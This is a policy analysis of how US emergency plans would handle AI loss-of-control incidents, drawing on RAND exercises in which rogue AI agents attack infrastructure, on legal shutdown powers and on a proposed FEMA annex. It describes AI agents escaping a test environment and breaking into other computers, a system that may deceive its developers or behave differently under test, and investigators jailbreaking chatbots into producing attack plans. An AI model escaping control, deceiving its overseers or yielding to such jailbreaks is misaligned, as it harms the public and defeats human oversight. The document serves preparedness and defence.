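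In the first turn, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, services are failing across the country, and other countries report similar attacks. The intelligence agencies do not know who is responsible.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to preempt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had acted alone, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks before the agent spread. They thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. Fear of further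 attacks pushed them toward more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

The players thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the cyber defenses of infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But every group doubted that the government could shut down connected machines on a large scale. The players did not know which machines were most at risk, so they relied on Homeland Security's general list of infrastructure sectors.

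The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to autonomous AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

Every group now wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which would presumably also damage equipment that hospitals and responders need. Every group wanted international cooperation, including with China, and at least some players in each run thought the defense would need AI. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, players disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, because people might also destroy systems needed to end the crisis.

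### How much four runs can show

The players concluded that they needed a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and that the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out. They also wanted a team that could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model, trusted communications, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. Much of this would depend on companies, because they employ most people with the right AI skills and the government would need the owners of affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing. Some players thought shutdown switches would have to be built into hardware, since agents could tamper with software switches.

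This is decent evidence of what experienced people find missing when they have to decide quickly. All four groups had the same trouble over shutting things down, so the problem was probably not peculiar to one group. The exercise cannot show how likely such an emergency is, because RAND wrote the scenario around a loss of control. No one tested whether the players' ideas would work. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and its analysts judged from notes which issues had mattered most. Four runs are few by RAND's standard. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants for a scenario about an AI-generated virus.

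The players may also have overlooked existing plans. Smith and colleagues never mention FEMA or the National Response Framework, though the framework would supply much of what the players asked for, including public information and help for people without power or water. The complaint that the country has no plan therefore seems too strong when applied to handling an attack's consequences, but about right for the shutdown.

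A second set of exercises, which a think tank ran in April and June 2025, supported a similar conclusion. Both scenarios began inside a leading AI company as it lost control of a system. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, existing ways of monitoring and responding lagged well behind what current and near-future models can do.

### When a loss of control becomes an emergency

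Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) described much of this problem in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, a year before RAND's exercise. They worked through three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign government steals a powerful model, and users get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They pointed out that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They wanted plans for specific scenarios, with triggers for activating them, and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies.

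Their loss-of-control scenario starts more quietly than RAND's. A company under pressure from competitors lets an AI system take over much of its research. Tests suggest that the system may soon be able to break out and copy itself to a remote data center, and the company's scientists cannot tell whether it is deceiving them. A few employees think this endangers national security but do not know whom in the government to call. At that point nobody outside the company has been hurt, so none of the usual triggers for federal help would clearly apply.

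RAND's July 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks have no common approach to raising the alarm, and there is no consensus on which capabilities or warning signs matter most. Governments mostly have to rely on developers' own tests and monitoring, though a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Waiting is risky because containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

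The existing triggers for federal help depend mostly on harm or the threat of it, and hardly at all on whether anyone controls the AI system. This would not matter much in the Robot Insurgency scenario, where people die and power and water fail on the first day. The attack would easily justify a federal cyber response and coordination by Homeland Security, and California could ask for an emergency declaration.

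A threshold would be most useful earlier, while the agents are still on one company's computers and easy to stop. When OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the June alert, no federal rule defined when an escape became a matter for the government.

The Institute for Security and Technology has since proposed a scale of warning levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same danger. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. At level 5, the means of controlling the system have fundamentally failed. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place because it was an isolated event that began in a test, which suggests level 2 at most, but it did measurable harm, which suggests level 4. If officials wanted to use the scale as a trigger, they would have to decide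 in advance how to classify such cases. A low threshold would produce many false alarms, though these would be a minor burden if reaching it required only a phone call.

### The scenario and the 15 Emergency Support Functions

Officials can activate some Emergency Support Functions (ESFs) without the others, according to FEMA's *Emergency Support Function 15 Standard Operating Procedures* (2025). By the second turn of RAND's scenario, the country would probably need 11 of the 15 ESFs, and whether it needed the other four would depend on the damage. The table gives a plausible division of the work and lists related tasks that no ESF clearly covers.

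| ESF | Active? | Likely work | Related task with no clear home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Transportation | Yes | Reopening roads, ports and airspace | Taking hijacked vehicles out of service nationwide |
| 2 Communications | Yes | Restoring telephone and data networks | Confirming that a private network is free of agents before it reconnects |
| 3 Public Works and Engineering | Yes | Emergency power, urgent repairs at water plants | Replacing control software that agents have altered |
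| 4 Firefighting | If fires start | Putting out fires in plants and vehicles | None |
| 5 Information and Planning | Yes | Combining reports of casualties and outages | Tracking where copies of the agents are running |
| 6 Mass Care | Yes | Shelter, food and water | None |
| 7 Logistics | Yes | Finding and moving generators and supplies | Deciding who gets scarce AI engineers first |
| 8 Public Health and Medical Services | Yes | Treating the injured, supporting hospitals | Checking thousands of medical devices for tampering |
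| 9 Search and Rescue | If people are trapped | Freeing them from buildings and wreckage | None |
| 10 Oil and Hazardous Materials Response | If plants leak | Containing chemical releases | Stopping the software that caused the leak |
| 11 Agriculture and Natural Resources | If food supplies suffer | Checking food safety, protecting livestock | None |
| 12 Energy | Yes | Restoring electricity and fuel | Cutting power to a data center where agents are running |
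| 13 Public Safety and Security | Yes | Reinforcing police, guarding key sites | Disabling hijacked robots in large numbers |
| 14 Cross-Sector Business and Infrastructure | Yes | Connecting companies with the government | Ordering a company to shut a system down |
| 15 External Affairs | Yes | Telling people what is safe to use | Deciding which devices people should unplug |

The Emergency Support Functions (ESFs) would cover most of what people in Los Angeles needed. Nearly all the remaining tasks involve finding the agents, forcing someone to stop them, or confirming that they are gone. ESF #12 could even hinder the shutdown, because restoring electricity might power a data center full of agents. Somebody would have to tell the Department of Energy which buildings to leave without power.

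Some ESFs deal with the causes of an incident. Firefighters put out fires, and police working under ESF #13 can stop a gunman. In its separate cyber role, CISA could help owners remove the agents from their computers, as Hugging Face did. If enough owners did this quickly enough, the agents would have nowhere left to operate.

This only partly closes the gap. CISA could not compel private owners to act, and agents that copy themselves could spread faster than technicians could remove them. One careless owner's systems might be enough to reinfect everyone else's.

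The functions might also handle the consequences less well than usual. The agents could retake a repaired water plant the same night, so crews might have to run it by hand for weeks. FEMA could plan for some services to fail repeatedly, but it would need far more generators, bottled water and staff than for a single blackout.

Plans for public information would also need work. FEMA's procedures for ESF #15 have annexes on subjects including cybersecurity, energy and radiological incidents, but none on AI. The radiological annex includes sample social media messages for use after a nuclear detonation. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, officials would have to write guidance from scratch on whether people should unplug their robots, a question that RAND's players could not settle.

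### Responding when the networks are compromised

Players in one of RAND's four runs said that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by the second turn, so officials could not rely on ordinary phones and email to coordinate any of this work.

Local responders would probably cope best. A fire crew has its own radios and does not need federal permission to rescue someone. Crews from different towns share training, so they can organize themselves with paper forms and a whiteboard. The federal government also has some backups. CISA runs a shortwave radio network for emergencies when phones and the internet are down, and FEMA has equipped dozens of broadcast stations with generators so that the President can still address the public.

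Those backups work well for short messages but are much less useful for moving the large amounts of information a national response depends on. Without the kind of data that guided the rationing of ventilators in 2020, officials would have to guess which region needed generators most, and might send them to the governor who pressed hardest for them.

False messages could do more damage than no messages at all. An agent that had read officials' email could send a convincing request for supplies or announce that a contaminated water system was safe. It might also imitate an official's voice. An engineer who received a genuine order to shut down a data center would then have good reason to suspect a trick. Agencies and companies could deal with this with fairly little effort by agreeing on codes and contacts beforehand, or by sending a person to the building. They could not easily make those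 arrangements during the emergency.

Investigators would also want to use AI, since they might have to examine millions of recorded actions. The advantage of a downloadable model like the one Hugging Face used is that they could run it on a computer with no network connection. They would need a clean copy from before the crisis, and would be wise to avoid a model closely related to the agents they were tracking.

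Together, these problems suggest that rescue and shelter could continue for some time after the networks failed, but national coordination would deteriorate quickly. The shutdown would probably be disrupted most because it depends most on coordination.

### Legal powers to halt a model or a data center

Congress has not given any federal official a general power to shut down a dangerous AI system, so Representatives Lieu and Moran have proposed a bill that would. Until such a bill becomes law, the government would have to adapt a power that Congress granted for another purpose.

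**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President block transactions and freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest. The President must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury already uses IEEPA to restrict some cloud services for Russia. A President could perhaps also use it to stop American cloud companies from renting computers to suspicious foreign accounts. IEEPA fits badly if an American company's model has gone wrong on American computers. The Berman Amendment also bars the President from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", and a developer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

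Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations in a war, a disaster or another national emergency, if national security or defense requires it. This power could plausibly extend to cell towers and to the radio links that control drones. The President can close facilities for wire communication only if there is a war or a threat of war. Lawyers would probably treat fiber-optic cable as wire, so this stricter limit would cover the connections that carry nearly all traffic between data centers.

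In the first turn of RAND's scenario, when China is under suspicion, a President could claim a threat of war and use section 706 to order network operators to disconnect a data center. A week later, officials would know that nobody had ordered the attack, so the legal basis for keeping the data center offline would be much weaker, even though the danger had grown. It is also doubtful that a data center is a facility for wire communication. No President appears to have used section 706 to shut down internet service, so courts have had no occasion to decide the question.

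FEMA used the **Defense Production Act**, a Korean War-era law, to obtain medical supplies during the pandemic. The act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which it defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. In principle, the President could take a data center's computers away from a dangerous model by allocating them to people defending the power grid. That would be a novel use of a law meant for obtaining things. A Lawfare analysis described the act's main powers as designed for steel mills and tank factories and an awkward fit for disputes over AI safeguards.

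The original Act also let the President requisition property, which would have been closer to what an emergency manager needs, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest of the Act is not always available either. It lapsed from October to November 2025, and most of its powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. President Trump invoked the Act in October to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*), so at least part of it was evidently still in use.

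The Act may be more useful for getting information. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI companies to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights, under an order that President Trump later rescinded. A similar order could help investigators get a developer's records during an emergency, though it would not stop the model.

Cutting off electricity might be simpler than any of this. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centers to be ready for disconnection when the grid runs short of power, so some places will have the equipment to do it. But the law is meant for power shortages, and a data center with backup generators could keep running for days.

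The government has used export controls to take AI models offline. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and it withdrew both models within hours. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by July 1, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

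The administration believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help users build cyberweapons. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find, but it obeyed the order. The episode is good evidence that a cooperative developer can withdraw a model from customers very quickly, even when it thinks the order is a mistake.

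The legal basis was much weaker. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a license for a particular export. It has regularly sent such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Fable's users send it questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the law did not already cover it.

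Commerce could answer that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the replies. This is a real concern that Anthropic has often raised. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rules treat ordinary software differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. On June 23, a legal technology company challenged the order in court.

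Even if the courts accepted Commerce's reading, the order would be a poor tool for stopping runaway agents. It was aimed at foreign access, and Americans lost the models only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving Americans. An order to cut off customers would also have done little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the most damaging ones ran on a model that had no customers. The ban on foreign employees might have made matters worse because, as Rozenshtein notes, it could exclude some researchers needed to fix a model.

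Withdrawing a powerful model during an attack also takes it away from defenders. Anthropic said security teams use the kind of capability at issue every day to protect their systems. If Commerce had sent its letter during RAND's scenario, some hospitals and utilities could have lost their best defensive tool that evening. An emergency order would need exceptions for them, and officials would have to decide quickly whom to trust.

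All these powers work best when the government can find a company that can still stop its system. By the second turn of RAND's scenario, an order to the developer would come too late, because the agents would be running on computers belonging to thousands of other people. The nearest precedent is still the FBI's cleanup of the Exchange servers, though the programs it deleted there did not reinstall themselves.

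## Proposals to write AI incidents into the response plans

The federal government has no plan for halting an AI system, even if an official has clear legal authority to do so. FEMA has written incident annexes for five kinds of hazard, none of them AI. Since 2025 the White House, a think tank and members of Congress have proposed ways to prepare for AI incidents, but most of the official work so far has gone into cybersecurity guidance.

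### The annexes FEMA already has

The general plan below the NRF is FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, published in March 2023. It had five incident annexes at the time, and FEMA has since issued new versions of two.

| Incident annex | Current version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | January 2017 | 2008 |
| Oil and chemical | By 2020 | June 2016 |
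| Food and agriculture | In place by March 2023 | August 2008 |
| Nuclear and radiological | May 2023 | 2016 |
| Power outage | January 2025 | 2017 |

Even the two newest annexes don't include AI in their lists of causes. FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025) lists accidents, significant cyber incidents and a large object from space among the possible causes of a long blackout, so an AI failure would have to count as an accident.

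Cyber incidents once had an annex in the *National Response Plan*, which the NRF replaced in 2008. They now have a separate plan, so anyone who wants to add AI has to choose between the NRF documents and the cyber ones. FEMA has also written annexes for tasks rather than types of incident. *Incident Annexes*, a FEMA web page from 2012, includes one on mass evacuation, and the *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025) now covers moving people, patients and animals.

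FEMA uses incident annexes when a particular hazard requires roles, tasks or resources that the general plans do not cover. That is a sensible test for whether AI incidents need one.

### What the nuclear annex settles

FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) is a good model for an AI annex because radiation incidents resemble AI incidents in some ways. Both require specialists, often begin at a company-run site, and involve a hazard that most of the public knows little about.

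The most useful page of the federal plan for nuclear and radiological incidents is a table that matches types of incident to lead agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission leads for incidents at plants it licenses, the Departments of Defense and Energy lead at their own facilities, and NASA leads if one of its spacecraft drops radioactive material on the United States. If someone causes an incident deliberately, Homeland Security and FEMA lead the response while the FBI investigates. The Environmental Protection Agency is the fallback for several types, including incidents at facilities that are unlicensed or whose owners cannot afford to respond. AI incidents would also need a fallback agency, because a developer might be bankrupt or unknown, or might have published a model that it can no longer recall.

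The annex also divides the work between agencies. If an accident at a licensed plant affects people off the site, FEMA may coordinate the federal response while the NRC keeps primary authority on the site. An AI annex could similarly put a technical agency in charge of dealing with the model and FEMA in charge of helping people.

The operator of a nuclear facility is usually the first to know about an incident, so notification starts there. Companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must tell the NRC and the state and local governments. The lead agency then informs Homeland Security's operations center. If a state asks the wrong agency for help, that agency has to notify the right one. Nuclear plants also have four standard emergency classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", so their staff don't have to decide on a threshold during an accident. Employees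 of AI companies currently have no standard scale and no obvious federal number to call.

The federal government has technical teams ready for radiation emergencies. One center models where a radioactive plume will travel, another collects and interprets measurements on the ground, and an advisory team recommends ways to protect people, food and the environment. State and local officials use this information and federal dose guidelines to decide whether people should evacuate or stay indoors. There is no comparable guideline for deciding how many altered patient records would justify withdrawing an AI model from every hospital that uses it.

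FEMA's planners expect radiation to frighten people who are in no danger. Some would crowd into hospitals, and others would flee safe areas and block the roads. The annex therefore treats clear and consistent public information as a way to save lives. An AI incident could also frighten people into doing harmful things. After a report that AI had tampered with medical devices, for example, some diabetics might switch off insulin pumps that were working.

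The annex relies on existing law and creates no new powers. It can assign a leader for each type of site because Congress had decided long before who would license nuclear plants and who would pay for accidents. FEMA could not give itself or anyone else the power to shut down a private AI model through an annex, but it could record which decisions have no clear legal basis, so that officials and Congress would know before an emergency.

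### From the AI Action Plan to voluntary practices

In July 2025, the AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine. This call is the closest thing to a presidential instruction on the subject, and its stated aim was to limit harm to critical services if AI systems fail. According to excerpts that Raunak and Cihon presented, NIST's task also covered equipment, including the "fly-away kits" that response teams carry to an incident.

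The NRF is existing incident response doctrine in any ordinary sense, so FEMA could reasonably cite the AI Action Plan to justify writing an annex. But the administration gave the work to NIST, which approached it mainly through cybersecurity. NIST proposed two workstreams in May 2026. The one on misuse and malfunction is closer to emergency management because it covers harm to national security and public safety.

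The main result since then came in October 2026, three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies moved quickly by federal standards, and their work should help a company that wants to respond well. But voluntary practices cannot settle which agency leads or what happens if a developer refuses to withdraw a model.

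NIST's workshop also heard an idea that would suit hospitals and utilities. Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, pointed out in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that engineers may need weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. Before anyone uses a system, it should therefore have a short-term containment plan for what to do with it during those weeks. A hospital might return to paper charts, or keep the AI running while a pharmacist checks every dose.

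Brennen also presented a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. The incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies began using AI agents widely, so the share without an attacker may well be lower now. The finding is still a reason to doubt that plans built around attacks will be enough.

Planners also need to know where AI could do the most damage, and the government knows less about that than it should. In December 2024, GAO reviewed federal agencies' first assessments of AI risks to infrastructure. None had fully measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. GAO asked Homeland Security to improve its guidance to the agencies. According to GAO, in February 2026 the department was waiting for the White House's wider review of preparedness policy and expected to finish the guidance by March 31, 2027. An annex written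 before then would rely on rather weak information about which services depend on AI.

### Proposals from outside the administration

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has made one of the fuller sets of proposals. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) argues for preparation partly because a disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. CNAS wants officials to prepare contingency plans for particular AI scenarios so they can act quickly. It also recommends regular exercises with companies, a way to review incidents afterward, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about responding in real time.

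CNAS would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, the lead agency for AI risks across the government. CAISI is well suited to judging whether a model is dangerous, but less obviously suited to leading in an emergency, since it has no field responders and little experience directing other agencies. CNAS mostly ties its incident response recommendations to CISA's playbooks and to the planned center for sharing information about AI threats. The recommendations do not mention FEMA or the NRF, so even if the government adopted all of them, someone would still have to connect them to shelters, generators and medical teams.

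Congress may already have provided a way to write an annex covering AI. In December 2022 it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires Homeland Security and FEMA to assess the gravest risks to civilization, including those from emerging technologies. RAND's 2024 assessment for the two agencies covered AI. The law also requires each federal interagency operational plan to include an annex on catastrophic incidents. FEMA could plausibly use these annexes for the most extreme AI disasters, but no public version appears to exist. A failure confined to payments or hospital records would probably be too small to qualify.

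Other bills have addressed parts of the problem. In 2023 Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd proposed that the Department of Health and Human Services write a strategy for public health threats from AI. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program at the Department of Energy, whose findings would inform plans for containing dangerous systems. Neither bill appears to have become law. Representatives Lieu and Moran's proposal to let officials order a shutdown would provide the legal power that an annex cannot. Officials would still need a plan for using that power, including how to protect hospitals that rely on the model being shut down.

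### GAO's attack plans and the January hearing

The next proposal may come from the Senate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026, describes tests of whether the most widely used AI platforms would help someone plan an attack. Investigators secretly prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Two of the platforms produced plans for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. Each platform took less than 12 hours.

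All four platforms resisted to some extent, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but investigators got past this with common techniques. One company examined more than 300 of the prompts and found that about a third had led to refusals and another third to less harmful responses, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests.

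GAO had experts check that the plans were workable, so the finding deserves to be taken seriously. However, GAO ran only one test on each platform, which shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often. The information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours, when doing so might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

The report makes a strong case for better safeguards but a weaker one for an AI annex. If someone carried out one of the bombings, the FBI would investigate, the President could declare a major disaster because there had been an explosion, and ambulance crews could treat the injured without knowing who had written the plan. An attack on the grid would fall under the power outage annex. Responders would benefit from a way to reach the AI company quickly, because its records might show whether the attacker had planned to attack a second target.

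Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one of her first hearings will be on AI risks and how to improve safety. The committee also oversees FEMA, so senators could use the hearing to ask who would lead the response to an AI incident, though the terrorist attack plans will probably get more attention.

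### China's listing of AI security

China's revised National Emergency Response Plan, which its leaders issued in February 2025, already lists AI security among the national emergencies it covers. The plan is roughly comparable to the NRF. It sets out general principles and levels of responsibility, and leaves the detail to specialized plans for particular kinds of emergency.

The listing presumably gives ministries and provinces a reason to prepare for AI incidents and a recognized category for reporting them. It does not by itself specify who would find a faulty model or restore a hospital's records. China appears not to have published a specialized national plan for AI incidents, although it may have internal plans.

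Chinese officials have less need for a response plan that gives them power over developers, because rules from 2023 already do. Companies that offer generative AI to the public are subject to registration and security reviews, and regulators can order them to suspend a service. The United States, by contrast, has detailed plans for helping people but no general power to stop an AI model. Copying China's listing would take only one line in the next edition of the NRF, but it would change very little without further work.

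### Four ways to proceed

The government could write a full AI annex, add AI to its cyber plan, issue a short guide to choosing a lead agency, or leave the plans as they are.

| Option | What it would settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full AI annex | Leadership, notification, technical help, key decisions and public messages | Slow to write and quick to go out of date |
| Additions to the cyber plan | Attacks on AI systems and break-ins by AI agents | Poor fit for harm that involves no breach or damaged data |
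| Short guide to choosing a lead agency | Who takes charge on the first day | Leaves later decisions open |
| No change | Nothing new, but the general plan still covers shelter, power and medical care | No agency has the job of stopping the source |

Emergency managers have good grounds for disliking the first option, a separate annex for AI incidents. If every new cause gets its own plan, agencies have to write, approve, teach and update all of them, and FEMA has few planners to spare. Staff also may not read the plan they need. FEMA took about seven years to replace its 2016 nuclear annex and eight to replace its 2017 power outage annex. AI models change every few months, so an annex with much technical detail would be out of date before agencies approved it.

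FEMA calls the power outage annex "source agnostic", and most of its detail would apply unchanged to a blackout caused by an AI system. An AI annex would not need to repeat that detail. Planners have already worked out, for example, that about 15 percent of backup generators will fail after 24 hours of continuous use. They have also decided to help maintain services where power should return within two weeks, and to send emergency aid selectively to places that face a longer wait.

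But the power outage annex deliberately omits a plan for restoring electricity. FEMA can leave that job to the utilities because they own the equipment, have repair plans and must meet federal reliability standards. Nobody has a comparable duty to withdraw or repair an AI model that hospitals and utilities depend on. RAND's players also found that the shutdown was the part they had no plan for.

A few decisions therefore seem to pass FEMA's test for an annex. Someone has to ask or order the developer to stop the model, decide whether some hospitals may keep using it, and confirm that repaired systems are safe to reconnect. No existing plan assigns these jobs. The jobs also change much more slowly than the technology, so a short annex limited to them need not go out of date with each new model. The supplement for the year 2000 problem is a precedent for keeping the general plan and adding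 only what a software failure requires.

The best argument for leaving the response plans unchanged is that CrowdStrike and OpenAI both acted without being ordered to. But these are only two cases, and neither company had much to gain by continuing. A developer might hesitate to withdraw a profitable model.

Officials seem most likely to choose the option of adding AI to the cyber plan, because NIST and CISA are already working in that direction. The addition would be worthwhile for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But the plan's update was still a draft in late November 2026, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, so an AI chapter could also wait a long time.

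The guide to choosing a lead agency should probably come first, since the President could issue one under Directive 44 without Congress and it might fit on two pages. A short annex could follow. FEMA is supposed to review its general response plan every four years, and the next review, due in March 2027, would be a convenient time to add the annex.

### A minimal annex

The annex should begin with a narrow trigger. It would apply when an AI system is causing serious harm, or could soon, and stopping it requires help from outside the organization that runs it. A faulty model in use at forty utilities would qualify. The National Security Agency's outage in November 2026 would not, because no AI system was misbehaving. An escape by AI agents from a company's test environment would qualify only if they had reached someone else's computers.

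The next part would be a table of leaders like the one in the nuclear annex. This is one plausible version:

| Situation | Who leads on the AI system | Who leads on helping people |
|---|---|---|
| Failure within one sector | The agency responsible for that sector | The same agency, with FEMA's support |
| Failure across several sectors | CISA, with technical advice from CAISI | FEMA |
| AI agents breaking into other organizations' computers | CISA and the FBI, under Directive 41 | FEMA, if essential services fail |
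| Cause unknown | CISA, until investigators identify it | FEMA |
| Developer unknown, bankrupt or unable to recall the model | CISA, as the fallback | FEMA |

CISA is a debatable choice after its staff cuts and its exclusion from the White House's AI task force, but the alternatives also have weaknesses. CAISI knows more about models, for example, but lacks CISA's regional staff and regular dealings with infrastructure owners. Choosing an agency in advance matters more than which agency it is. If the President later issues a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA would coordinate the overall response and CISA would remain responsible for the AI system. The annex should say this explicitly, because the change of leadership during COVID-19 caused a lot of confusion.

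For notification, each large developer would give the government a contact who can stop a model at any hour, and the government would give developers one number to call. Whoever answered would have to pass the report to the right agency. Participation would be voluntary unless Congress required it, but most developers would have little reason to refuse.

The annex would also need to list experts from CAISI, the national laboratories and universities whom the lead agency could call on the first day. Their main job would be to check what the developer was telling the government, as Energy Secretary Steven Chu's scientists did with BP. They would need tools that work without an internet connection and access to the developer's logs. Experts from rival AI companies might know the most, but the annex would have to deal with their conflicts of interest.

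The most important page would list the decisions, with the official who makes each one and the law that official would rely on:

- **Watch or stop.** Brennen's guidebook would have every response policy deal with the choice between surveillance and interdiction. Watching an AI agent for an hour might show where else it has spread, but this is hard to justify if it is altering patients' doses.
- **Exceptions.** Some hospitals or utilities may be safer with a faulty model than with none. The agency responsible for their sector should decide, because it knows what they can do by hand.
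- **Evidence.** Restoring an earlier version of a system can erase the record of what went wrong, so someone has to say when investigators have copied enough.
- **Restarting.** The developer should not be the only one to judge that its model is safe to use again.

For some of these decisions, the planners would have to write that no federal official has clear authority over a private developer. They could then list the closest existing powers, such as export controls or the Defense Production Act, with an honest opinion of each from government lawyers. Doing this legal research in advance would be much better than starting it on the day of the emergency.

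Public messages could be short drafts with blanks for the product's name. People would mainly need to know which devices and services to stop using, which are still safe, and where to get help if they can't pay or can't reach a doctor. A final page would list funding sources, mainly agencies' own budgets and the cyber response fund.

These proposals would be of little use without practice. In a simple early exercise, an official could call a developer's emergency number on a Sunday night, ask for one model to be stopped in a test environment, and time how long the company takes to confirm that it has found every copy. In July 2026, OpenAI took several days to find every copy.
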